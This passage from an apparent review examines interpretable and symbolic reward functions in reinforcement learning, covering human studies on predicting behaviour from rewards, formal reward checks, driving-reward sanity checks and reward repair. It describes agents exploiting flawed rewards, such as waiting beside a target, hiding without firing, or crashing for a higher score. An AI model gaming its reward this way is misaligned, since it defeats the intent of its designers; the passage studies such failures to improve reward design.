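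At each stage, the algorithm adds the test that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences. It then removes tests that contribute too little, with an optional penalty for each leaf. The finished trees had about 20 leaves. Bewley and colleagues describe them as broadly competitive with neural networks and robust when preferences were scarce or partly wrong.

A decision tree only crudely approximates a smooth reward, because every state in a leaf gets the same reward. An agent gains nothing by improving within a leaf. If 20 leaves divided a cart's speeds from 0 to 24 equally, the agent would get the same reward at 1.3 as at 2.3. A tree therefore suits tasks in which a few thresholds matter more than fine adjustments.

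The result may not carry over to IRL. Preferences show which trajectories are bad, whereas a set of demonstrations usually contains only good ones. Bewley and colleagues also collected new trajectories and preferences as the agent trained, which made it possible to correct mistakes in the tree. Trees learned from preferences can still be wrong. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), which introduced the approach, reports compact rewards in four environments but also some failures. With a fixed set of trajectories, some trees treated a side effect of good behaviour as its cause. With new trajectories added during training, some settled on a poor reward too early.

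### Which losses would a longer formula fix?

A symbolic reward can lose accuracy because its inputs omit relevant information, the formula is too short, the search misses a better formula, or there are too few demonstrations. Only the second is a reason to use a longer formula.

**Missing features.** Suppose the cart's reward formula can use only its new speed. A cart that starts at speed 2 and pushes with effort 7 reaches speed 8, and so does one that starts at speed 14 and pushes with effort 1. The true rewards are 3.1 and 7.9, but the formula must give both carts the same reward. Baimukashev and colleagues faced this problem on all four robots, because the state contains neither the torques nor the forward position that the ground-truth reward uses. A longer formula might find better substitutes among the joint velocities, but it can't distinguish two actions that lead to the same state.

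A network with the same inputs has the same problem, but it has an advantage when the missing quantity is in an image, because it can learn to extract it. *GRACE* suggests letting programs call object detectors, or leaving one difficult part of the reward to a small network. FLORA's object tracking already does something similar. The code around the network stays readable, but a reader has to trust the part that identifies the objects.

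**A formula can be too short to express the true reward.** If a length limit restricts the cart's reward to speed − c × effort, the return from a steady effort is proportional to that effort, so the best effort is always zero or the maximum, whatever the value of c. Adding a squared term fixes this. The half-cheetah results fit this pattern, since formulas with products of variables did better than a plain weighted sum. To test for this cause, researchers can raise the limit and check whether the trained policy's true return improves. A better fit to the demonstrations isn't enough, because a longer formula may be fitting noise.

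The search may miss a good formula even when it is within the length limit. Petersen and colleagues' generator, for example, missed a short sum of powers. Allowing longer formulas makes this problem worse by adding candidates. In a simulation, researchers can detect it by scoring the true reward with the search's own scoring rule. If the true reward scores higher than the returned formula, the search caused the error. If it scores lower, as it did against r = speed on the first two cart recordings, the data or the scoring rule caused the error.

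GRACE may have fallen short on Humanoid because its search failed to find a good reward, as Sapora and colleagues' explanation implies. GAIL and AIRL matched the ground-truth policy on this robot, which suggests that missing features aren't the main cause. But GAIL's policy learns from a discriminator that changes throughout training, while GRACE has to produce one fixed reward, so part of the gap could come from that difference rather than from readability.

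**Too few demonstrations.** When Xu and colleagues reduced FLORA's demonstrations from five to three, its ranking score stayed at 0.80 in the usual positions but fell from 0.57 to 0.42 in new ones. Ten demonstrations raised the scores only to 0.84 and 0.58, so most of the remaining error in new positions must have had another cause. A longer formula tends to make a shortage of data worse because it can fit more coincidences. This may be why keeping every candidate feature lowered the CartPole score in Baimukashev and colleagues' work. Bewley and colleagues cite similar evidence that larger reward models are more likely to rely on coincidences instead of causes, and give this as one reason for pruning their trees.

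## Whether people can predict behaviour from a readable reward

A symbolic reward that is somewhat less accurate than a neural network could still be the better choice if people can tell from it what the agent will do. But a reader who can work out the reward for a single step and decide which of two recorded trajectories has the higher return may still fail to predict how an agent trained on the reward will behave.

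### Scoring, ranking and predicting

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes to the same door. The short route has 4 steps, and on one of them the robot crosses ice and may fall. The safe route has 9 steps and no ice. The reward for each step is

r = −1 − 20 × fall

where "fall" is 1 if the robot falls on that step and 0 otherwise. Assume that a fall doesn't delay the robot and that there is no discounting.

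A reader needs only the formula, the recordings and arithmetic to score steps and rank trips. An ordinary step gets −1 and a step with a fall gets −21. The short trip returns −4 without a fall and −24 with one, and the safe trip returns −9.

To predict which route a trained robot will take, the reader also has to know how slippery the ice is. If p is the chance of a fall, the short route returns −4 − 20p on average, which equals the safe route's −9 when p is 0.25.

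| Chance of a fall | Short route | Safe route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −6 | −9 | Short |
| 0.2 | −8 | −9 | Short |
| 0.25 | −9 | −9 | Either |
| 0.3 | −10 | −9 | Safe |

The reward is the same in every row, so someone who knows the formula but has never seen the ice can't predict which way the robot will go. The best choice also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 and the ice on the second step, the best choice changes at a chance of about 0.15, because discounting reduces the penalty for the last few steps of the long route.

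A reader who knows all this can predict the best policy, but training may produce a different one. Suppose that p is 0.2 and the robot tries the short route three times, then sticks with whichever route has the better average so far. A single fall in those three trips lowers the short route's average to −10.7, which is enough to make the robot switch to the safe route. The chance of at least one fall, and so of switching, is 49%. Real algorithms usually make many more attempts, but they can also settle on a poor policy too early.

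Some algorithms learn policies that vary the route. For example, if soft actor-critic's bonus for unpredictability has a weight of 1, the best policy at p = 0.2 takes the safe route 27% of the time.

The main advantage of a readable reward for prediction, if people can use it, is that a reader can work out the threshold of 0.25 from the formula in one line and so know the best route for every kind of ice. A computer can train a policy on a neural reward and show what happens, but each training run covers only one set of conditions. Readability adds little to scoring and ranking, which a computer can do just as well with a neural reward.

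### Choosing the matching video

The most encouraging result comes from *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), which used three small tasks: a robot that carries a suitcase, an arm that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger and keeps its battery charged. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves, as tables of scores for taking an action while a given fact is true. For example, one reward gives 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase.

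Fifteen people saw a reward table for each task and chose, from three videos, the behaviour that matched it. They were right in 41 of 45 answers (91%), compared with the third expected from guessing. When a list of goals replaced the table, they were right 93% of the time. Of the 30 people in the main study, including a second group given a different assignment, 21 had never taken an AI course.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the three videos let participants rank behaviours instead of predicting them. A participant can add up the scores in each video and choose the highest total, without having to think of the best behaviour. That works in Rani and colleagues' tasks, where every action has one certain outcome, but it could fail on the icy route. A reader who sees one video of a short trip without a fall and one of the safe trip would get totals of −4 and −9 and choose the short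 route, even when the chance of a fall is 0.3 and the trained robot would avoid that route.

Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not apply to larger tasks or to tasks that involve chance.

The participants also judged their own performance poorly. In the prediction task, 80% found the reward tables more challenging than the goals, although accuracy was nearly identical and neither the time taken nor the reported workload differed significantly. The mismatch was larger in the second group. Its 15 members watched a behaviour and then wrote a reward or a list of goals that would produce it. They got 47% of the rewards and 18% of the goals right, yet 87% said goals were easier to specify.

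Four out of five of the goals people wrote were wrong, but writing them hadn't felt difficult enough to make people suspect this. Most of the wrong goals included something that was true only in the middle of the video. For instance, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end. After the researchers edited the videos to highlight when a fact stops being true, five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. So the original gap probably had more to do with the videos than with goals themselves.

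### Knowing the reward and planning with it

A harder test is to have people produce the best behaviour themselves. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) did this with a 5-by-5 grid in which every square had a reward between −1 and 1. In one version the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other it was random. The researchers again supplied the reward. Participants saw it as a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight coloured regions.

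They then answered two questions. One asked them to rank a set of features by importance, and the score was the overlap between their pairwise comparisons and the true ones:

ranking score = comparisons in both lists / comparisons in either list

If the true order is A, B, C and a participant answers A, C, B, the two lists share "A above B" and "A above C". They differ on B and C, which adds "B above C" and "C above B" to the total, so the score is two shared comparisons out of four, or 0.5.

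The other question asked for the best path from a start square to a goal square. Its score compares the participant's path with the best and worst possible ones:

planning score = 1 − (best return − participant's return) / (best return − worst return)

This score gives generous partial credit. If the chance of a fall on the ice is 0.1 and the worst possible route returns −16, a reader who wrongly expects the robot to take the safe route still scores 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

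The researchers varied how faithfully the map showed the reward. They measured the map's *distortion*, which is the average squared error of the best guess you can make about a square's reward from knowing its region. If a region merges squares worth 0.2 and 0.6, the best guess is 0.4 and the distortion is 0.04. Fifty-one people took part, and the analysis included 45 of them.

Higher distortion went with lower scores on both questions, more strongly for ranking (correlations of −0.83 on the random grid and −0.97 on the regular one) than for planning (−0.68 and −0.63). Some of this decline is unavoidable, since nobody can rank two squares correctly from a map that merges them. Oddly, in the combined analysis, a map with no distortion corresponds to a planning score of about 1 but a ranking score of only 0.35, which is close to what guessing would give. The ranking scores are therefore better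 evidence of a trend than of how much people understood.

In a second experiment with 47 people, the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, and participants planned a path that collected coloured samples. More accurate maps were again linked to better ranking scores, but Sanneman and colleagues found no significant link between map accuracy and planning, even though moving around the grid involved no chance and no training. They suggest that the more complicated pictures in this experiment may explain this.

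Understanding a reward is also statistically distinct from understanding the behaviour it produces. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches an agent's, and tested them on people. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, found two components, one reflecting agreement about the features and their weights and the other reflecting agreement about the resulting behaviour. A study that only tests people on the weights may therefore not show whether they can predict the agent's behaviour.

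### The cost of a longer list

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward while varying the number of features. More features reduced people's understanding and increased their workload. Giving people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, which is encouraging for symbolic rewards, but complete or nearly complete information also increased the workload.

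Abstractions, which group related features together, supported understanding better than every other approach except direct information, and they reduced workload in the more complex settings. A summary could therefore be a good compromise for a reward like the half-cheetah's, since "run forward, don't bounce, and keep certain joint angles in step" is easier to take in than its 12 products. However, Sanneman warns that the right abstraction depends on the domain and the user, and a poorly chosen summary could leave out the term that matters.

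### Rules written in temporal logic

The evidence on temporal logic is much less encouraging. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people to decide whether sets of rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that can include numerical limits. Some participants already knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such rules. The researchers supplied the rules themselves, rather than using a learning algorithm to produce them.

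On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They did better on rules that worked than on rules that didn't, because they tended to approve what they read. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and people familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

The corridor from the previous discussion of temporal logic shows how this can happen. The agent starts between a key and a door and must reach the key first. Consider the rule

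once(key) and once(door)

A reader may approve the rule after imagining the agent fetching the key and then going to the door, because this trajectory satisfies it. But an agent that moves right to the door and then left twice to the key also satisfies the rule, and it fails the task. To reject the rule, the reader has to look for a trajectory that nobody intended, which takes much more effort than confirming that the intended one fits.

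*STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), tested whether people would make fewer such mistakes after active learning, in which students work through problems instead of only reading. Accuracy averaged 65% and didn't differ significantly among people who had no active learning, people who had it, and people who also received feedback on their answers.

These results don't transfer directly to numerical rewards. A reader has to consider every trajectory that a rule allows, but only needs to find the best one under a reward. However, a rule's yes-or-no answer is simpler than a sum of weighted terms. The studies do show that an explicit notation doesn't necessarily help people judge behaviour, even when they know the notation.

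### Showing behaviour instead of the reward

If people struggle to predict behaviour from a reward, one could show them the behaviour. *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (Huang et al., 2019) describes a simulated self-driving car with a reward specified by the researchers. The car chose examples of its own driving to help people work out that reward, so the people were in effect doing IRL. It chose them using a model of how people draw conclusions from examples, and the researchers tested several such models. Examples chosen with some of these models made people better at anticipating the car in new situations.

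How well people can predict behaviour depends on which examples they see. Suppose a viewer knows that the delivery robot's penalty for each step is 1 but doesn't know its penalty for a fall. If the robot takes the short route when the chance of a fall is 0.01 and the safe route when it is 0.9, the viewer learns only that the penalty for a fall is between about 5.6 and 500. If the chances are 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the same two choices narrow the range to between 16.7 and 25. Someone who saw the second pair could predict the robot's choice on most kinds of ice.

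Randomly chosen videos would rarely fall so close to the threshold. The examples also have to show that the robot would have behaved differently under other conditions. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, an MIT thesis, similarly suggests showing people counterexamples of alternative behaviours when teaching them about an agent.

A video of the robot in its usual surroundings is probably the quickest way to learn what it does there. The formula helps more when something changes, provided the reader knows what changed and by how much.

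### Experts judge one step at a time

Expertise in reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed experts writing rewards by hand. The experts typically gave each combination of state and action a number to match how good they thought it was. But an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, so numbers that each look sensible can together specify the wrong task. GRACE's program for reaching an object has this kind of flaw, because an agent gets the most reward by waiting beside the target.

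Booth and colleagues also found that experts overfit their rewards to a particular learning algorithm. A reward that works well with the algorithm used during design can work poorly with another, or with the same algorithm under different settings. Readers therefore also find behaviour harder to predict, because they can't tell from the formula which algorithm it suits.

These experts were writing rewards, and people might be better at reading a reward than writing one. But the experts misjudged what a reward would lead to, and a reader has to work out the same thing. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, consider it as hard to evaluate whether a finished reward is correct as to design one.

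This can be reconciled with the finding by Rani and colleagues that lay participants wrote correct rewards about half of the time. Their tasks had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so judging one step at a time did much less harm.

### Learned rewards remain untested

All the studies so far used rewards or rules that the researchers had written. A learned reward is harder to read because it can contain accidental patterns, stand-ins for missing variables, and potential-based shaping, which can make even a correct reward misleading.

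The designers of symbolic IRL methods have done little to fill this gap. Sapora and colleagues call GRACE's programs "inherently interpretable and verifiable", and interpretability is one of the questions their experiments address. But the paper's evidence for it is a count of how often later programs reuse functions from earlier ones, and no readers took part. Xu and colleagues judged FLORA's programs by how well the programs ranked attempts and trained robots, and the results in Bougie and colleagues' abstract don't include a test with readers either.

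One recent experiment does involve a learned reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm. The study compares giving them no guidance, having them first watch the robot act on its learned reward, and giving them an explanation that names the feature the robot hasn't learned properly. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) had already argued that people who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding will teach it more efficiently.

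However, participants in the 2026 study read the name of one feature rather than the whole reward, and the researchers made sure that the name was always correct. The study measured the quality of participants' next demonstrations. Someone could give a better demonstration after reading "distance to the table" without being able to predict the robot's path.

The designers themselves misread the half-cheetah and PixelCopter rewards, even though they knew their systems far better than an ordinary user would. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary users would read such formulas correctly, but a handful of mistakes don't show how often people misread them.

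A direct test would take fairly little work, because Baimukashev and colleagues have already retrained the half-cheetah on edited versions of its reward. Researchers could show one group the original formula, a second group a video of the original gait, and a third group both. Each person would predict how the retrained robots move and state how sure they are. Repeating this with changes to the robot's body or to the ground would show whether the formula helps when the video no longer matches the conditions.

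### Is a short reward enough?

The case for short rewards is strongest in small tasks without randomness, where Rani and colleagues' participants almost always matched a reward to the right behaviour. The 2022 comparison of explanations also supports short rewards, because people understood rewards with fewer features better and direct information about the reward worked throughout. A plant operator who knows how the plant responds might do equally well with a short formula, because they can supply the knowledge it lacks.

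The opposing view is that a readable reward raises people's confidence more than their accuracy. Siu and colleagues' results support this most directly, but only for logical rules. Rani and colleagues' second group preferred the format in which they made more mistakes, which supports the view less directly because preference isn't the same as confidence. None of these studies measured confidence before and after people read a numerical reward, so the claim that reading one causes overconfidence is still a guess.

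The guess is plausible because a reader can fully understand a short formula and still know only part of what determines the agent's behaviour. The delivery robot's reward has just five nodes, but a reader who thinks the chance of a fall is 0.1 when it is 0.3 will predict the wrong route. Neither a shorter formula nor a more careful reading would correct that mistake. On present evidence, a short reward helps people who already understand the task and its environment, while other readers should test their predictions before relying on them.

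## Checking and correcting a readable reward

A reader can prove a lot about a reward formula using only algebra, even if they can't predict what the trained agent will do. They can find the formula's highest and lowest values, whether increasing each variable raises or lowers it, and whether any state scores higher than the intended goal.

### What a reader can prove without running an agent

The cart's reward is speed − 0.1 × effort². If speed stays between 0 and 24 and effort between 0 and 12, the reward lies between −14.4 and 24, because more speed always raises it and more effort at the same speed always lowers it. These bounds are correct but loose, because the cart can't reach its top speed without pushing. Including the rule that the new speed is half the old speed plus the effort narrows the range to between −2.4 and 14.5.

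Some variables have no fixed direction. One is the back thigh's velocity in the half-cheetah's learned formula, because its effect depends on forward speed.

Checking the goal means comparing whole trajectories. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reprint a reward that Isele and colleagues designed for a car crossing a junction:

r = −0.01 − 10 × collision + 1 × arrival

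"Collision" and "arrival" are 1 on the step when they happen and 0 otherwise, and either one ends the episode. A step lasts 0.2 seconds. The car has 20 seconds to cross, or 60 seconds (300 steps) if something blocks its view. With the longer limit and no discounting, the possible returns are:

- arrival after n steps: 1 − 0.01n, which is at least −2
- running out of time: −3
- collision after n steps: −10 − 0.01n, which is at most −10.01

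Every arrival therefore scores higher than every timeout, and every timeout scores higher than every collision. The proof depends on the time limit, because if the car had more than 1,001 steps, or about 200 seconds, crashing immediately would score higher than waiting for the time to run out.

A constraint solver can do the same check for longer formulas. It searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions, or proves that none exist. The engineer gives it the reward and the rules of the environment, then asks for a counterexample, such as a crash whose return is at least as high as that of some trajectory without one. With the 300-step limit, the solver would prove that no such crash exists. With a limit of 1,100 steps, it could find an immediate crash, which scores −10.01, and a car that waits until the end, which scores −11.

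*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses a solver to check rewards that divide a task into subtasks. The solver verifies that the agent can't finish the task without completing every subtask. A subtask condition that is always true would pass this check, so the solver must also find several trajectories in which the condition is never true. These checks cover only trajectories up to a fixed length, in a simplified model of the environment.

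A correct bound may also rule out less than it seems to. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to refute false mathematical conjectures by finding a case that satisfies every hypothesis but violates the conclusion. Satisfying the hypotheses earns up to 0.25, violating the conclusion earns 0.65, and a correct format earns 0.10. A correctly formatted answer gets 0.35 if it only satisfies the hypotheses and at least 0.75 if it violates the conclusion, which stops the model from earning a high reward by ignoring the conclusion. But a correctly formatted answer that violates the conclusion and satisfies three of four hypotheses gets about 0.94, even though it does not refute the conjecture.

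A proof about a reward doesn't guarantee how a policy trained on it will behave. The junction proof shows how the reward ranks outcomes, but a badly trained car could still crash every time. FLORA's policy-invariance theorem has the same limit because it covers only optimal policies, and training may not find one. The training signal may not even preserve a proven order. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives an ordering of total rewards but warns that it guarantees nothing about the signal for individual tokens after normalisation.

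### Sanity checks on published driving rewards

The junction reward ranks a crash below waiting, but it doesn't follow that the car will be careful. Suppose that a crossing takes 20 steps and returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting for 20 seconds returns −1. If c is the chance of a crash, crossing and waiting are equally good when

0.8 × (1 − c) − 10.1 × c = −1

This gives c = 0.165, so the best policy crosses even when the chance of a crash is nearly one in six. When something blocks the car's view, the longer time limit raises the penalty for waiting to 3, and the acceptable chance of a crash rises to its highest value, 35%.

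Knox and colleagues use this kind of calculation as one of eight sanity checks for rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. The rewards were short, explicit formulas, and most failed.

| Problem | How common it was |
|---|---|
| The reward includes hints about how to drive, such as staying in the centre of the lane | 13 of 19 papers |
| A drive that crashes halfway scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
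| The reward accepts more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would cause | 9 of 9 rewards |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 design processes |
| The paper doesn't fully describe the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The remaining checks are for loopholes, missing outcomes and outcomes that the reward counts twice. The last check would flag the taxi reward's overlapping penalties for local roads and road segments.

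Hints about how to drive aren't always harmful, but none of the eight closely examined papers that used them separated them from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. One of the nine rewards in the crash comparisons was for a racing game, so road-safety standards don't apply to it. But even under the most cautious of the nine, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for the drunk teenager.

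Such a flaw is easy to see in the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, which gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. Knox and colleagues describe the damage as a number from 0 to 1, so the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route receives about 500, compared with 0 for a parked car.

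A car that can't yet drive may learn from a large crash penalty never to move, which is a practical reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward shouldn't change with the learner's skill. They suggest starting from a better policy, or using a smaller penalty early in training and raising it to its true value later.

They also recommend their checks as a partial test of learned rewards, though some of the checks take a lot of work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards. It says it is impractical to verify by hand that a driving reward never encourages bad behaviour, and proposes generating dangerous scenarios automatically as a first step.

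### Testing a reward with a few questions

People who can't write down their reward can often say which of two trajectories they prefer. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) uses such preferences to build a short test for robots. The test assumes that the person and the robot both score states with a weighted sum of the same features, and that the robot acts optimally under its own weights. Each correct answer from the robot limits what its weights can be. With the right questions, a robot that passes must also behave optimally under the person's reward.

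For example, suppose a robot cart's reward is a × speed − c × effort², and the person prefers a steady effort of 7 to efforts of 2 and 12. The reward ranks 7 above 2 only if c/a is below 0.154, and above 12 only if c/a is above 0.073. If it matches both preferences, the steady effort that maximizes it must be between 4.5 and 9.5. Comparing 7 with 6 and 8 instead would narrow this range to between 6.5 and 7.5, so the choice of questions matters more than their number. If the robot's weights are readable, the person can skip the questions and check c/a against these limits directly.

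On a small grid with a goal, ordinary squares and water, two questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. One compared reaching the goal with walking over more ordinary squares, and the other ordinary squares with water. In a driving simulator with computer-generated preferences, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six of the 100 preferences collected. Accuracy fell to 72% in a pilot with preferences from real people, but we can't tell from a pilot whether the cause was inconsistent answers, unsuitable features or something else.

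Brown and colleagues' test can detect a misaligned reward but can't fix it. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) combines checking with learning. The system learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, then explains it in selected states by showing how much each feature contributes. If the person rejects an explanation, the system offers explanations from other rewards that fit the demonstrations, and the person picks the closest one. This repeats until the person approves.

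One example is a self-driving car that has only seen dogs accompanied by people. Nobody can tell from the demonstrations whether the car should stop for a dog alone, but anyone who sees a low weight on "dog" can tell what the car has learned. For a weighted list, the explanation is the list of weights. Each choice between two random explanations halves the remaining candidates on average, so seven choices should eliminate about 99% of them.

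Mahmud and colleagues tested this on five small simulated tasks. For tasks with weighted lists, they used 256 demonstrations and 64 choices between explanations. The resulting rewards predicted preferences in unfamiliar situations better than rewards learned from rankings alone. Adding demonstrations beyond 128 didn't help the ranking-only method on these tasks, because the extra demonstrations still didn't show the unfamiliar situations. The paper reports no human participants, so it shows that correct feedback is useful but not that people can provide it.

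### Looking inside a neural reward

Some of these checks don't need a readable formula. A computer can calculate whether a crash gets a higher reward than a parked car as easily with a neural reward as with a three-term sum. Researchers can also find out what a network responds to.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, checked a learned reward with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They trained a network to predict the reward in a grid game, where an agent gets 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The true reward depends on the difference between the images before and after a move, but the saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not, and tested this with artificial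 images. The output was close to 1 when they removed the goal, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even though the agent had reached the first.

This flaw is serious, but it did little harm in a new version of the game with two goals, where the researchers had expected trouble. The network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. A policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The flaw would matter if the game contained an object that deleted the goals, because the network would reward the agent for touching it.

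Saliency was also a poor guide to the policy in Seaquest, an Atari game. The reward network's output depended mostly on the score display and became much noisier when the display was removed. Yet policies trained on the network earned 58% of the return of policies trained on the true reward when the display was removed, and only 41% when it was present. Saliency maps count every change in the output, but many changes to a reward don't affect which policy is best. A person reading a reward formula also has difficulty telling which changes matter to the policy.

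In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) try to make the reward model itself easier to inspect by using a differentiable decision tree. Each branch sends a state left or right with some probability, so ordinary backpropagation can train the tree on preferences between trajectories.

The main example is the pole-balancing task CartPole. The true reward is 1 while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. In the random training trajectories, the pole usually fell long before the cart left this range. The learned tree, which has three branches and four leaves, clearly rewards small pole angles but has no clear boundary for the cart's position. The table shows average true returns out of 200, using the tree's most probable path.

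| Starting position | Tree | Neural network | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge of the allowed range | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

The tree would have seemed perfect if tested only near the centre. Kalra and Brown found the flaw by reading the tree before training a policy, and they argue that finding it in the network required training one. But the reward has only two inputs, cart position and pole angle, so a plot of the network's output over both would show the same missing boundary without training a policy.

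Trees could be more useful when such plots are impossible, but the evidence there is mixed. In the Atari game Beam Rider, Kalra and Brown examined the game images that each branch sorted most confidently. They found that the tree gave no reward for the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy, possibly because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Many agents trained on the tree's reward then hid at one end of the screen and never fired, as did agents trained on a neural reward. The best tree also scored lower than the neural network, averaging 94.9 against 254.9 on Beam Rider and 29.3 against 48.9 on Breakout over the middle half of the runs.

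The best Beam Rider score came from averaging over all the leaves, so a reader can't trace the reward to a single path. Deeper trees were also harder to interpret. Kalra and Brown read the trees themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would find the same flaws.

Inspection methods still rely heavily on individual judgement. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers typically interpret saliency maps by eye, for one agent in a few states. It found only two earlier studies that analysed the maps systematically. The paper covers policies rather than rewards, but inspecting a reward by eye has the same weakness.

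### Editing a reward and retraining

When a check finds a fault, an engineer can delete a term, change a weight or add a constraint, then retrain the policy. The edit may take seconds, but it can change behaviour in situations the engineer didn't consider.

Suppose an engineer raises the junction reward's collision penalty from 10 to 1,000. With the 20-second limit, crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 0.18%. The table shows average returns at two junctions where even the best driving carries some risk.

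| Junction | Chance of a crash | Crossing, old penalty | Crossing, new penalty | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.1% | 0.79 | −0.20 | −1 |
| Busy | 0.5% | 0.75 | −4.20 | −1 |

The best policy still crosses at the quiet junction, but at the busy one it now waits until time runs out. Waiting may be the right decision there, but an engineer who retested only the quiet junction would miss the change. The earlier proof wouldn't reveal it either, because arrivals still rank above timeouts, and timeouts above collisions.

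Adding a constraint avoids part of this problem. If the engineer requires the chance of a crash to stay below 0.1%, the acceptable risk no longer depends on how long the car may wait. But at a busy junction, waiting may be the only policy that meets the constraint.

Deleting a term can be riskier than it looks. Suppose that a car always sees pedestrians and dogs together and learns this reward for stopping:

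r = 5 × pedestrian + 5 × dog − 7

Stopping for a pedestrian with a dog has a reward of 3, so the car stops. If an engineer deletes the dog's term because the dog seems irrelevant, stopping for the same pedestrian has a reward of −2, and the car drives on. The dog's term contained half of the credit for the pedestrian, so the engineer has to refit the remaining weights after deleting it.

There is little evidence on how well people make such repairs. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants used words and demonstrations to correct a robot arm that moved incorrectly. A system called FLEX used the corrections to revise the features in its learned reward, and participants saw the updated behaviour before making the next correction. By the end of the sequence, FLEX had learned their intended reward and kept performing well, while the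 alternatives got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The study measured the repair of a learned reward, but the software edited the features based on participants' corrections to the arm's behaviour.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* also has people repair a reward through demonstrations. In its two tasks, the robot had not properly learned the feature for a nearby person or a laptop. The researchers refitted the reward with maximum-entropy IRL after each participant's corrections, then scored the trajectories selected by the refitted reward against the ground-truth reward. This tests whether the repair improves behaviour, which is more informative than asking participants whether they understood the reward.

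*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps a human-written reward and adds a learned correction based on people's preferences between trajectories. The method favours small repairs by mainly correcting steps that the original reward scores too high. A reader of the repaired reward has to understand both the original formula and the correction, which would be difficult if the correction were a neural network.

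Kalra and Brown leave repairing a faulty tree to future work. The half-cheetah edits are the closest test of changing a learned formula directly, but the designers chose and made those edits themselves. Nobody seems to have measured whether other people can find a fault in a learned formula, edit the formula and get the behaviour they wanted after retraining.
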